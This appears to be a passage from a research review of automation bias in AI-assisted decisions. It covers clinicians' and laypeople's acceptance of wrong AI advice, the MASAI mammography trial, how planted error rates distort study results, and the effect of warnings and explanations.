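Experience seems to help professionals resist some wrong advice. Like the 2023 mammography study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared people with different levels of experience. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, reading each scan once with AI and once without. The table compares the three levels of experience in both studies. Its last two columns cover scans on which the AI raised a false alarm.

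| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear, without AI | Brain scans rated clear, with AI's false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestion about a mammogram was wrong. They may have been better at resisting the suggestion, or just better at reading mammograms. The brain scans are a fairer comparison, because all three groups did about equally well on them without AI. The AI's false alarms strongly affected the inexperienced readers and had no overall effect on the very experienced ones. But each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so a few readers with unusual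 habits could have produced the pattern.

Much of this evidence is about false alarms. In the mammography study too, inexperienced radiologists followed the AI significantly more than the others when it suggested too high a category, which is a false alarm. An expert can examine the spot marked by a false alarm and decide that it is harmless, but has no particular spot to examine when the AI misses something. This may be why the readers in the 2026 study found so many fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed, even though they read screening mammograms as part of their work. None of these studies directly compared how experience protects against the two kinds of error.

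*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, also cites evidence that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. It describes a separate simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to below the level without advice. People also deferred to the AI more when its output was harder to check independently. If experts defer less, one reason may be that they can check an answer faster.

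A much larger study, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), found no sign that experience determines who benefits from AI overall. It analysed 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI, covering 324 patients and 15 possible findings. The researchers did not plant any of the AI's errors. Radiologists estimated the probability that each finding was present, and Yu and colleagues measured how far each estimate was from the correct probability on a scale from 0 to 100.

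With AI, some radiologists' average error fell by as much as 1.4 points and others' rose by as much as 1.3. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict AI's overall effect on a radiologist, whether separately or together. Radiologists' accuracy without AI did not predict it either.

The AI's accuracy mattered much more. Radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average when the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the correct probability, but rose by 16.8 points when the estimate was off by more than 80. Errors that large had little influence on the overall result because they were very rare, affecting 371 readings compared with 176,130 in the most accurate group.

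These results are compatible with the studies in which experts resisted wrong advice better. Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of all the AI's advice, most of which was close to correct. An expert might lose less from bad advice but also gain less from good advice, because they would often have been right anyway, so the net effect could be about the same as for a novice. Yu and colleagues also compared radiologists who had up to six years of experience with those who had more, which could hide a difference between true beginners and veterans.

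The direction of the AI's error also mattered. Radiologists' error rose by 2.9 points when the AI put a probability 20 to 40 points too high, and fell by 2.7 when the AI put it too low by the same amount. A low estimate from the AI might help if radiologists' own estimates tended to be too high, since it would pull them towards the truth. Yu and colleagues caution that too many factors vary together for them to identify the cause from their data. The result differs from the 2026 mammography study, where the AI's misses did the most damage. That study counted a missed cancer as a complete failure, however small the change in the reader's estimate.

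### Do weaker professionals gain the most?

The crossover formula gives some support to the common assumption that AI helps the least skilled people most, but Yu and colleagues show that a study can easily exaggerate this pattern. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a case without AI will probably do better on the same case with AI, even if the AI has no effect, because the bad luck is unlikely to recur. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

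Weaker radiologists seemed to improve significantly more when Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on the same cases, but the relationship was no longer significant when they used separate cases for each.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a 2026 study, may not apply to professionals because its 185 participants were medical students who had not yet begun their clinical training. After using AI, 65 became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 did not change. The students who had done worst before using AI gained most, but some of that gain may be regression to the mean. Students whose accuracy changed in either direction rated the AI as more influential than the rest did, so they could tell that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether it had made them more accurate.

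Skill still matters when people use AI. In Yu and colleagues' study, radiologists who were more accurate without AI were generally also more accurate with it. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that junior clinicians using AI did worse than senior ones using AI, after adjusting for the type of scan. Without that adjustment, the difference was not statistically significant. An organisation that replaces experts with novices using AI should therefore not expect the same results.

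Familiarity with technology differs from expertise and may not protect people at all. In the experiment on grades, the AI label had a significant effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but not on older, less educated or less confident teachers. Megalokonomou calls this "counterintuitive and concerning". The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if its size hardly differs between them. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons. They found no significant difference by years of teaching experience.

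### Professionals also ignore good advice

The radiologists in the 2023 mammography study chose a different category about a fifth of the time even when the AI suggested the correct one. This is disuse by the usual definition, but it may partly reflect real disagreement about borderline mammograms, because BI-RADS ratings involve judgement.

Doctors have also struggled to benefit from language models. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an earlier randomised study found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. A later GPT-4 trial found a modest improvement. Today's models are much better, and Microsoft's system outperformed physicians working alone, but greater accuracy won't help doctors who don't use a model's answers.

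*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot* tested an AI that listened to simulated consultations and made suggestions while the physician was still talking to the patient, and found a sign of over-reliance. This is a reasonable concern with such systems because an early suggestion can shape which questions the physician asks. The physician may then never collect the evidence that would have exposed a mistake, whereas in an experiment with written cases, all the evidence is already on the page.

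### What happens in real practice?

Clinicians sometimes accept errors by automated systems and treat patients based on them. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, describes an earlier study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. The study can't show whether the computer did more harm than good, because it leaves out patients who benefited from correct readings.

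Randomised trials can measure this balance. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial. In ordinary screening there, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, an AI marked suspicious findings for the radiologists and estimated each woman's risk, which determined whether one or two of them read her mammogram, according to Lund University. Earlier results showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

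The final analysis counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, and HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate with AI was 12% lower, or about 82 women compared with 93. A difference of 11 women could easily be due to chance, so the trial shows that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse, but it doesn't show that AI prevented interval cancers.

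Other results favoured AI more clearly. Ordinary screening detected 73.8% of cancers, and screening with AI detected significantly more, according to epocrates. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so AI did not increase false alarms, and it reduced radiologists' work. Women in the AI group were also less likely to be diagnosed with aggressive or advanced cancer in the following two years, according to ecancer.

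Radiologists could still have missed the AI's errors. Suppose an AI marks 85 of 100 cancers and misses the other 15. The table uses detection rates from the 2026 mammography study for the 15 missed cancers, and invented rates for the rest.

| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 85 cancers the AI marks | 63 | 76 |
| 15 cancers the AI misses | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 74 | 82 |

In this example, the AI's misses cause radiologists to overlook five cancers they would have found without it. But its marks help them find 13 others, so the total found rises by eight. A trial that compared only the totals would correctly show that AI improved screening, but it would not show that radiologists overlooked five cancers because of the AI.

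Interval cancers don't separate these effects either. Some were present but unnoticed at the screening, and others are new (Science Media Centre Spain, *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*, 2026). An unnoticed cancer might reflect misuse, if both the AI and the radiologist missed it, or disuse, if the AI marked it and the radiologist dismissed it. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to compare the AI's marks on the original mammograms with the radiologists' decisions. To find out whether the AI had caused a miss, they would also need to know what the same radiologists would have decided without it.

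The trial also changed more than one thing at once. The AI decided which mammograms still got a second reader, and it marked findings on the images. The results support this combination, but they may not hold where AI is used differently, such as only to give advice.

There is less evidence about AI agents in everyday care. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review from November 2026, found 13 reports on systems that met its definition of an agent. Only two of those reports evaluated nurses using an agent in live work. The review found no study of who was held responsible, or what patients could do, after an AI made an error. The reports did not establish lasting benefits for patients, though the review did not conclude that these systems are unsafe.

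Some systems depend on the vigilance of the people they advise. CONCERN, an early-warning system for hospitals, calculates an hourly risk score from when and how often nurses check on each patient, because nurses tend to check more often on patients who worry them. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that CONCERN led to faster treatment and better outcomes. But nurses who see a low score might check on the patient less often, which would keep the score low. If the patient then got worse, the system would have less of the information it needs to warn them.

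## How does the choice of test items distort estimates of real-world harm?

To learn how people respond to wrong advice, researchers have to show them many examples of it. If an assistant is wrong 2% of the time, someone who works through 50 ordinary items will see one error on average, and more than a third of participants will see none. Researchers therefore plant errors or choose items that the assistant gets wrong. In the experiments with professionals where the number of wrong items is known, the advice was wrong on 30% to 100% of items.

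That is a reasonable way to measure how people respond to an error, but it makes the average over all items hard to interpret, because the average depends on how many wrong items the researchers included. An assistant can seem to harm people's performance in one study and improve it in another, even if the same people take part and behave the same way in both.

### From the error rate in a study to the error rate in use

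*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants tried to solve seven reasoning puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. Most participants could ask a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for help. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

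The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% of the puzzles it got right and 31.5% of those it got wrong. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so people who had it solved about 51% overall, a gain of 5 percentage points.

To estimate the result at another error rate, we can give the two figures different weights. If r is the share of puzzles that the chatbot gets right, then:

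accuracy with the chatbot = r × 71.0% + (1 − r) × 31.5%

| Chatbot wrong on | Accuracy with the chatbot | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of puzzles | 69% | +23 points |
| 20% | 63% | +17 points |
| 50% | 51% | +5 points |
| 64% | 46% | 0 |
| 90% | 35% | −10 points |

Every row uses the same answers from the same people. If they had behaved the same way at every error rate, an experiment with 90% errors would have found that AI makes people worse at reasoning, and one with 5% errors would have found a large benefit.

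The chatbot breaks even when r is (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5), or 0.36. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 0.26 to 0.46. The real uncertainty is larger because this range treats each person's seven answers as independent.

The crossover formula gives 0.42 if we use the acceptance rates that Shaw and Nave report. Participants who opened the chat followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. But the 79.8% includes people who would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway, and the formula needs the share misled by wrong advice among people who would otherwise have answered correctly.

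Comparing the groups gives an estimate of that share. Wrong advice cut accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, so it made wrong about 31% of the answers that would have been right. Right advice corrected about 46% of those that would have been wrong. With these rates the formula gives 0.36, which matches the other calculation because both now use the same three figures.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis of earlier experiments, uses a similar comparison for data sets in which participants gave no first answer. It calculates an acceptance rate for each case and averages the rates, counting a case as zero if everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI. A data set with many such cases will therefore show lower acceptance, even if people are just as easy to persuade on the other cases.

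The choice of denominator can change how often people seem to follow wrong advice. When people opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. But they opened the chat on only 53% of the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, so they followed it on about 42% of all the puzzles where it was wrong. If the chatbot were wrong on 5% of puzzles and people followed it at the same rate, they would follow wrong advice on about 2% of all puzzles.

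In the quiz tournament, by contrast, teams gave up a right answer for a wrong AI suggestion on only 1.7% of the questions they had first answered correctly. Gor and colleagues included questions where the AIs were right too, so the figure doesn't show that quiz players are nearly 50 times better at resisting bad advice. If the AIs had made twice as many errors on the questions that teams first got right, and the teams had behaved the same way, the figure would have roughly doubled.

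The mix of test items can even determine which of two designs looks better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right on exactly 75% of items, so success at following right advice counted three times as much toward overall accuracy as success at overriding wrong advice. Across four versions of the interface, from plain to rich, people lost 0.88 points in overriding wrong advice for every point they gained in following right advice. With errors on 25% of items, each point gained this way raises overall accuracy by about half a point. If errors made up more than 53% of items, the same trade would lower accuracy, and the plainest interface would have the highest accuracy.

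### An experiment in which the AI was almost always wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform. Everyone could decline to answer, and some participants could get advice from the language model Step 3.5 Flash.

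In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. The drop was large in all five experiments. In the last one, the AI's answer appeared automatically, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask for advice.

People with AI also got fewer questions right. When no money was at stake, they answered 9.2% correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. They gave wrong answers to about 90% of questions, roughly twice as many as people without AI. Yet they were more confident in the one experiment that asked about confidence, where their average rating was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without AI.

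The researchers used an extreme error rate so they could tell sensible delegation from a loss of caution. If the AI had usually been right, people would have had a good reason to give an answer instead of saying "I don't know". Because its answers were nearly all wrong, people stopped suspending judgment without having gained any knowledge.

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain the result. Their tool was indeed unreliable, but participants may not have known how bad it was. Someone who has found chatbots right nine times out of ten could reasonably expect the same here. So the study shows that a wrong answer is enough to stop most people from saying "I don't know", but not that they were careless. The researchers note that nobody has tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" responses as much.

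They also state that they did not aim to estimate how accurate AI assistants are. When they put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one, about a character's vehicle, but often answered the others correctly. A reader who took the fall from 27.5% to 9.2% as the effect of using AI would be generalising from questions that only some models get wrong.

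We can't reweight this result, because no group received correct advice. But suppose, as a guess, that people given correct advice would have answered 80% of the questions correctly. People would then do as well with an AI that was right on only 26% of the questions as they did alone. With an AI that was right on four of the six, their accuracy would rise from 27.5% to about 56%.

### How one aid can score 0.96 or 0.19

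Reweighting requires the error rate in real use, which may be hard to define. The FAA's conflict probe warns air traffic controllers, up to 20 minutes ahead, that two aircraft may come too close. Rein and colleagues calculated its reliability from engineering tests on recorded traffic around Washington. The recordings contained few conflicts because controllers resolve most of them before they happen, so the engineers shifted some flights in time to create more.

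They defined a conflict as two aircraft coming within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. They tested the probe on about 17,000 encounters, in which two aircraft came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet. With the best settings, its reliability was 0.964 if every case where it correctly gave no alert counted as a success, and 0.192 if none did. The first figure is far above the 0.65 crossover that Rein and colleagues had estimated from experiments, and the second is far below it.

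The published rates imply roughly 146 hits, 14 misses, 589 false alarms and 16,251 correct silences. The table shows how reliability depends on the number of silences we count.

| Correct silences counted | Reliability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 |
| 5,000 | 0.90 |
| All 16,251 | 0.96 |

Some FAA researchers argued that the full count was too generous, because a controller wouldn't worry at all about aircraft 24 miles apart. Leaving out every encounter without an alert is too harsh, since the probe should get some credit for not alerting on a near miss that a controller would have had to examine. If about 1,000 of the encounters were like that, the probe would be at the crossover. Rein and colleagues concluded that they needed advice from people who work in air traffic control to decide which encounters to count.

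The choice also affects how large an improvement looks. With all silences counted, better settings raised reliability from 0.918 to 0.964, which seems modest. Positive predictive value nearly doubled, from 10.5% to 19.8%, which would mean about four false alarms for every true one instead of nearly nine. But that measure also depends on the engineers' choices. If the test had contained half as many conflicts, only about 11% of the alarms from the better settings would have been true.

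Suppose an AI assistant handles 900 trivial requests without a mistake and gets 20 of 100 difficult ones wrong. It is right 98% of the time overall, but only 80% of the time on the requests anyone would think of checking. Someone who reweights a study of difficult requests should use 80%.

People may also choose when to consult an AI. In *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025) had ten dental specialists test a system for diagnosing mouth lesions. The specialists said that in practice they would use such a tool mainly for complex or ambiguous cases, not for one case after another as in the study. If an AI is right on 95% of all cases but only 70% of the ones people bring to it, its accuracy in actual use is 70%. With Shaw and Nave's results, that would reduce the gain from 23 points to 13.

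### Why a reweighted estimate can still be wrong

The calculation assumes that people respond to right and wrong advice in the same way whatever the error rate, that the items in the study are like those in real use, and that people's motivation and working conditions stay the same. Shaw and Nave's third experiment shows how much this last assumption can matter. Some of its 450 participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They overrode 42% of the wrong answers they saw in the chat, compared with 20% for the other participants.

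| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Reweighted effect at 50% errors | +7 points | −1 point |
| Reweighted effect at 5% errors | +24 points | +15 points |
| Break-even accuracy of the chatbot | 31% | 53% |

The participants with pay and feedback did better in every condition, but they had less to gain from the chatbot because they were much better at solving puzzles on their own. The break-even figures are rough because each participant answered only one puzzle without the chatbot. The margin of error on that measure alone puts the break-even point anywhere from 14% to 48% for the group without pay and from 34% to 71% for the group with it. Even so, it would be unwise to apply a break-even point from unpaid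 volunteers to people whose jobs depend on being right.

#### People adapt to how often they expect a problem

Radiology has a version of this problem with enriched test sets, which contain far more disease than radiologists see in ordinary work. Only a few women in every thousand screened have cancer, so a researcher measuring how many cancers radiologists miss can't easily wait for enough cases to turn up.

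*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether results from such sets carry over to breast screening in the clinic. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancer stayed at about 1% of cases. Six of the same radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

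For a screening programme with 100 cancers, reweighting the 12% miss rate from the enriched set would predict 12 missed cancers, but the 30% miss rate in the clinic implies 30. Reweighting corrects for the number of cancers, but not for how radiologists' behaviour changes when cancers are rare. In the later session, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them.

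The radiologists also raised false alarms on 27% of the healthy cases in the enriched session and 20% in the clinic, although that difference could be due to chance. It fits the shift in criterion that researchers usually find when targets are rare. Evans and colleagues describe laboratory work by Gur and others in which the share of abnormal cases changed radiologists' confidence ratings but not how well they could tell abnormal cases from normal ones. Telling radiologists what to expect can also change how they work, even when the share of abnormal cases stays the same. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* re-analyses two studies by Reed and others, each with 22 experienced radiologists. The researchers showed them sets of 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, but told them to expect 9, 15 or 22 abnormal ones. The radiologists spent an average of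 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image when they expected 9 abnormal ones, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 22. An introduction that warns participants about an AI's mistakes could similarly affect how carefully they check its output.

Adding test items may change behaviour too. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested the effect of inserting fake targets in a simulated screening task. Participants found more of the targets, but in one experiment their false alarms almost tripled, so they had not become better at telling targets from normal images. Researchers who add errors to an assistant's output may likewise make people more suspicious, and then underestimate how many errors those people would miss in ordinary use.

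However, participants can only adapt to errors they notice or expect. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people's confidence did not fall significantly as the chatbot gave more wrong answers, so they may hardly have adapted to its 50% error rate. If so, the experiment's results might not change much with a more accurate chatbot, at least until people had used it long enough to rely on it more.

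We can also calculate the most harm that adaptation could do. Suppose the chatbot was wrong on 5% of puzzles, and people trusted it so completely that they solved none of those. Their overall accuracy would be 67.5% instead of the reweighted 69.0%, still far above the 45.8% they would achieve alone. But wrong answers on those puzzles would rise from 3.4% of all puzzles to 5%, an increase of almost half. That increase would matter a great deal if each error could injure someone, but less if greater trust also led people to accept more of the chatbot's right answers.

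#### Planted errors may fall on different items

A planted error can fall on any item, including one that a good assistant would never get wrong. Natural errors probably fall more often on items that are hard for the assistant, and many of those are hard for people too, as Xu and colleagues found. This difference changes how much harm wrong advice does, but whether it increases or decreases the harm depends on what we want to measure.

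Suppose that people working alone would solve only 20% of the puzzles the chatbot gets wrong, instead of the 45.8% in the experiment. If wrong advice still spoils 31% of their right answers, their accuracy on those puzzles falls from 20% to 14%. That drop of 6 points is much smaller than the 14-point drop in the experiment, but people now get 86% of the puzzles wrong, compared with 68.5%. A study with planted errors would therefore exaggerate the harm the chatbot causes and make people look better at catching its errors than they are.

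The reverse can happen when an assistant fails at something people find easy. If people would have been right 90% of the time without it, accepting an error does more harm than in the experiment, though they may also be more likely to notice the error. None of these studies compared natural and planted errors on the same task, so the size and direction of the bias are uncertain.

Shaw and Nave's planted errors were also unusually tempting. Each was the answer that comes to mind first, and many participants would have given it without the AI. People might more easily reject a less plausible error, such as an answer in the wrong units, but have more trouble rejecting an invented legal case that they would have to look up.

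#### People may work differently in a study

Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains why radiologists missed fewer cancers in the enriched session. If anything, they would expect radiologists to try harder when a real patient's health seems to be at stake. The result does seem to fit the natural expectation that people are more careful when they know researchers are watching. If they are, studies would underestimate how many errors get past people at work.

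*The "laboratory" effect* (2008) found contrary evidence. Nine experienced radiologists read mammograms in a laboratory, including some they had read earlier in the clinic. The researchers compared the radiologists' laboratory decisions to call women back for more tests with the original decisions about the same mammograms. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another there.

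Evans and colleagues found more missed cancers in the clinic, while *The "laboratory" effect* judged performance by both the cancers found and the healthy women correctly cleared. The studies also selected their cases differently, so their results are not direct opposites. But together they give little support to the idea that being studied reliably makes professionals more accurate, so adjusting a study's results for extra alertness would be risky.

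Participants also often work through a long series of items. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, list experiments on over-reliance with 20 to 50 tasks each. They suspected that this tires people and makes them less careful, so they asked 47 people to identify the professions described in 50 short biographies. An AI suggested a profession for each, and exactly one in every five suggestions was wrong.

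People who did all the tasks in one sitting accepted about 47% of the AI's errors at the start and about 60% at the end, according to a line fitted to the results. The error rate stayed the same throughout, so the rise was not caused by putting more errors at the end. Two researchers could therefore get different results from the same people if one stopped after 10 tasks and the other after 50.

The cause is less clear. Zhang and colleagues gave other participants the tasks in sessions of five, at least an hour apart, but these people accepted more errors on average. Their acceptance rose over the series if the AI explained its answers and fell slightly if it didn't. Some found the many sessions annoying, so the breaks may not have made the work less tiring. People may also come to trust an AI more over time, in which case acceptance would also rise outside the laboratory.

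Radiologists also speed up during long sessions. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* re-analysed six studies that used enriched sets of 27 to 100 cases. Readers spent 9% to 23% less time per case as a session went on. In the sessions with 100 chest X-rays, 100 chest CT scans or 60 bone X-rays, they found fewer abnormalities or raised fewer false alarms towards the end.

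AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* reports the researchers' warning that changes in performance during a session won't carry over to clinical practice if readers were merely adapting to the test set. For example, a reader who at first expects an unusual number of abnormal cases might adjust that expectation after seeing some normal ones. If readers were instead losing concentration, the problem could be worse over a full day in the clinic. A session of 50 items may therefore exaggerate over-reliance for someone who asks an AI two questions a day, and understate it for someone who approves its output for eight hours.

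### What a study should report

Researchers should explain how they chose their test items, so that readers can judge what the results apply to. They can answer different questions with a random sample of the assistant's ordinary work, a set of its known failures and a set of planted errors. Readers also need to know which version of the model produced the errors, since a newer one may not make them. Marcoccia and colleagues describe their items well, explaining why they chose their film questions and printing other models' answers.

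Studies should report results separately for items the AI got right and items it got wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues note that some studies look only at whether people with AI do better overall than people without it. Readers can't reweight a single overall result to match how often the AI is wrong in real use.

Studies also need to measure how people perform without the AI on each group of items, because people may find the AI's natural errors harder than the items it gets right. Xu and colleagues report this for the 122 questions on which their AI was least confident. The AI answered 37.7% of these correctly. People gained 17.4 points from its advice where it was right and 5.3 where it was wrong, for a weighted average of about 9.9 points, which matches the overall improvement. The same two gains may not hold for questions on which the AI is confident, because those questions are probably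 easier.

Researchers should also report the assistant's error rate in real use and which items that rate covers. If the rate is unknown, they can report the result for a range of rates, along with the rate at which the assistant does as much good as harm. They should weight different kinds of error separately where possible, because missed cancers and false alarms, for example, can affect people differently and do very different amounts of harm.

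When a study's results are reweighted to match real-world error rates, a small sample of right advice can become a serious weakness. Suppose a hospital's AI has produced 10,000 readings, of which 300 were wrong, and a study tests doctors on 30 wrong readings and 30 right ones. Each wrong reading in the study then stands for 10 in the hospital, and each right reading stands for about 323. If doctors accept half of the wrong readings, that represents 150 errors, while wrongly rejecting just one of the 30 right readings represents about 323. The overall estimate depends heavily on how often doctors reject right advice, which a study with so few right readings measures poorly. To estimate it well, researchers should test many more right readings than wrong ones.

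Researchers should state the assumptions behind the reweighted estimate, and they can test the most important one, that people accept wrong items equally often whatever the error rate. They could give two groups the same 20 wrong items, mixed with 20 right items for one group and 380 for the other, making the error rates 50% and 5%. Because the second group's series is longer, they would also need to compare answers given at the same point in the series, or have the first group do 360 unrelated tasks as well. If both groups accepted the wrong items equally often, the researchers could reweight with more confidence. If the second group accepted more of them, its results would be the better guide to an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time.

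## What brings reliance closer to what the error rate warrants?

Telling staff to be more suspicious of an assistant's answers would lead them to accept fewer wrong ones, but probably fewer right ones too. With a very reliable assistant, as in the earlier example, rejecting slightly more right answers can cancel the gain from catching more errors. A remedy that only makes people accept fewer answers can therefore replace misuse with disuse, which will look like a success in a study that measures only misuse.

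### Warnings and accuracy figures

Telling people how often an assistant errs does not always correct their reliance on it. Participants in the dot experiments knew that their aid was right 93% of the time and still used it too little. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether drawing attention to an assistant's errors helps.

Participants played doctors and sorted tissue images into healthy and diseased by judging whether dark or light cells were in the majority. For the first 60 images, they also saw a label from a simulated AI, which was wrong on ten images that all had the same close mix of dark and light cells. They then sorted 25 more images without the AI to test whether they had picked up its bias.

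In the first experiment, 175 students learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or neither. In the second, half of the 198 people recruited online read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that never had the AI. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of image that the AI got wrong.

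| Experiment and message | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The first experiment gives only limited support for stating the error rate instead of the accuracy. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group with no figure, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted images, and the gap between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could be due to chance. The group with no figure made the best estimate of the AI's error rate (22%, when it was really 17%) but followed its mistakes most often, so people can have a fairly good idea of the error rate and still not act on it.

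The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment. In the third, it made no significant difference while the AI was on, and both groups with the AI made at least eight times as many errors on these images as people without it. After the AI was switched off, the warned group no longer differed significantly from the people who had never used it, while the unwarned group still did. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced how much people adopted the AI's bias. The second experiment is better evidence for this than the third, where the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other even after the AI was switched off.

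In the third experiment, people with the AI made errors on about 6% of all 60 images, whether or not they were warned, while people without it made errors on about 3%. Even with a warning, an AI that is right 83% of the time can do little to help people who are right about 97% of the time without it.

The warnings caused no obvious disuse, since people did about as well as before on images that the AI labelled correctly. But anyone who ignored the AI could still judge the images by looking at the cells, so disuse might not have lowered their accuracy. A warning might do more harm on a task where people need the AI's help. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 study by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model if it came with an explicit warning about bias.

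The second and third experiments also compared an AI that called healthy tissue diseased with one that called diseased tissue healthy. The type of error had no significant effect on how often people followed the AI or on how well the warning worked. This doesn't contradict the alarm experiments, in which false alarms and misses had different effects. Here the AI labelled every image, so participants saw a "negative" label when it missed a disease, rather than no signal, and neither kind of error had any consequences for them.

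### Confidence and reasons for each item

A general warning that the AI makes mistakes applies equally to its right and wrong answers. To reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, people need information that differs between right and wrong answers. A confidence score can provide this, but only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. That was barely true of the model Xu and colleagues tested.

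*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several displays on visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern, and on logic questions from the US law-school entrance test. Each display had 20 participants, who answered ten questions, of which the AI got six right. "Recovery" in the table means giving the right answer when the AI was wrong.

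| Task and display | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Puzzles: answer and AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Logic: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic: answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
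| Logic: answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the logic questions, the AI's explanations reduced both misuse and disuse, so they would have been the best display at any error rate. Perhaps a written argument was easier to check against the question than a description of a pattern. Even with the explanations, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

On the puzzles, the probabilities seem to have led people to reject more of the AI's answers, both wrong and right. If those rates held, the probabilities would be the better display for an AI that is right 60% of the time, but the explanations would be better for one that is right more than about 72% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the differences between the displays were not statistically significant.

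Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people tried to solve puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and stayed about the same when they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation.

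### Letting the system decide the confident cases

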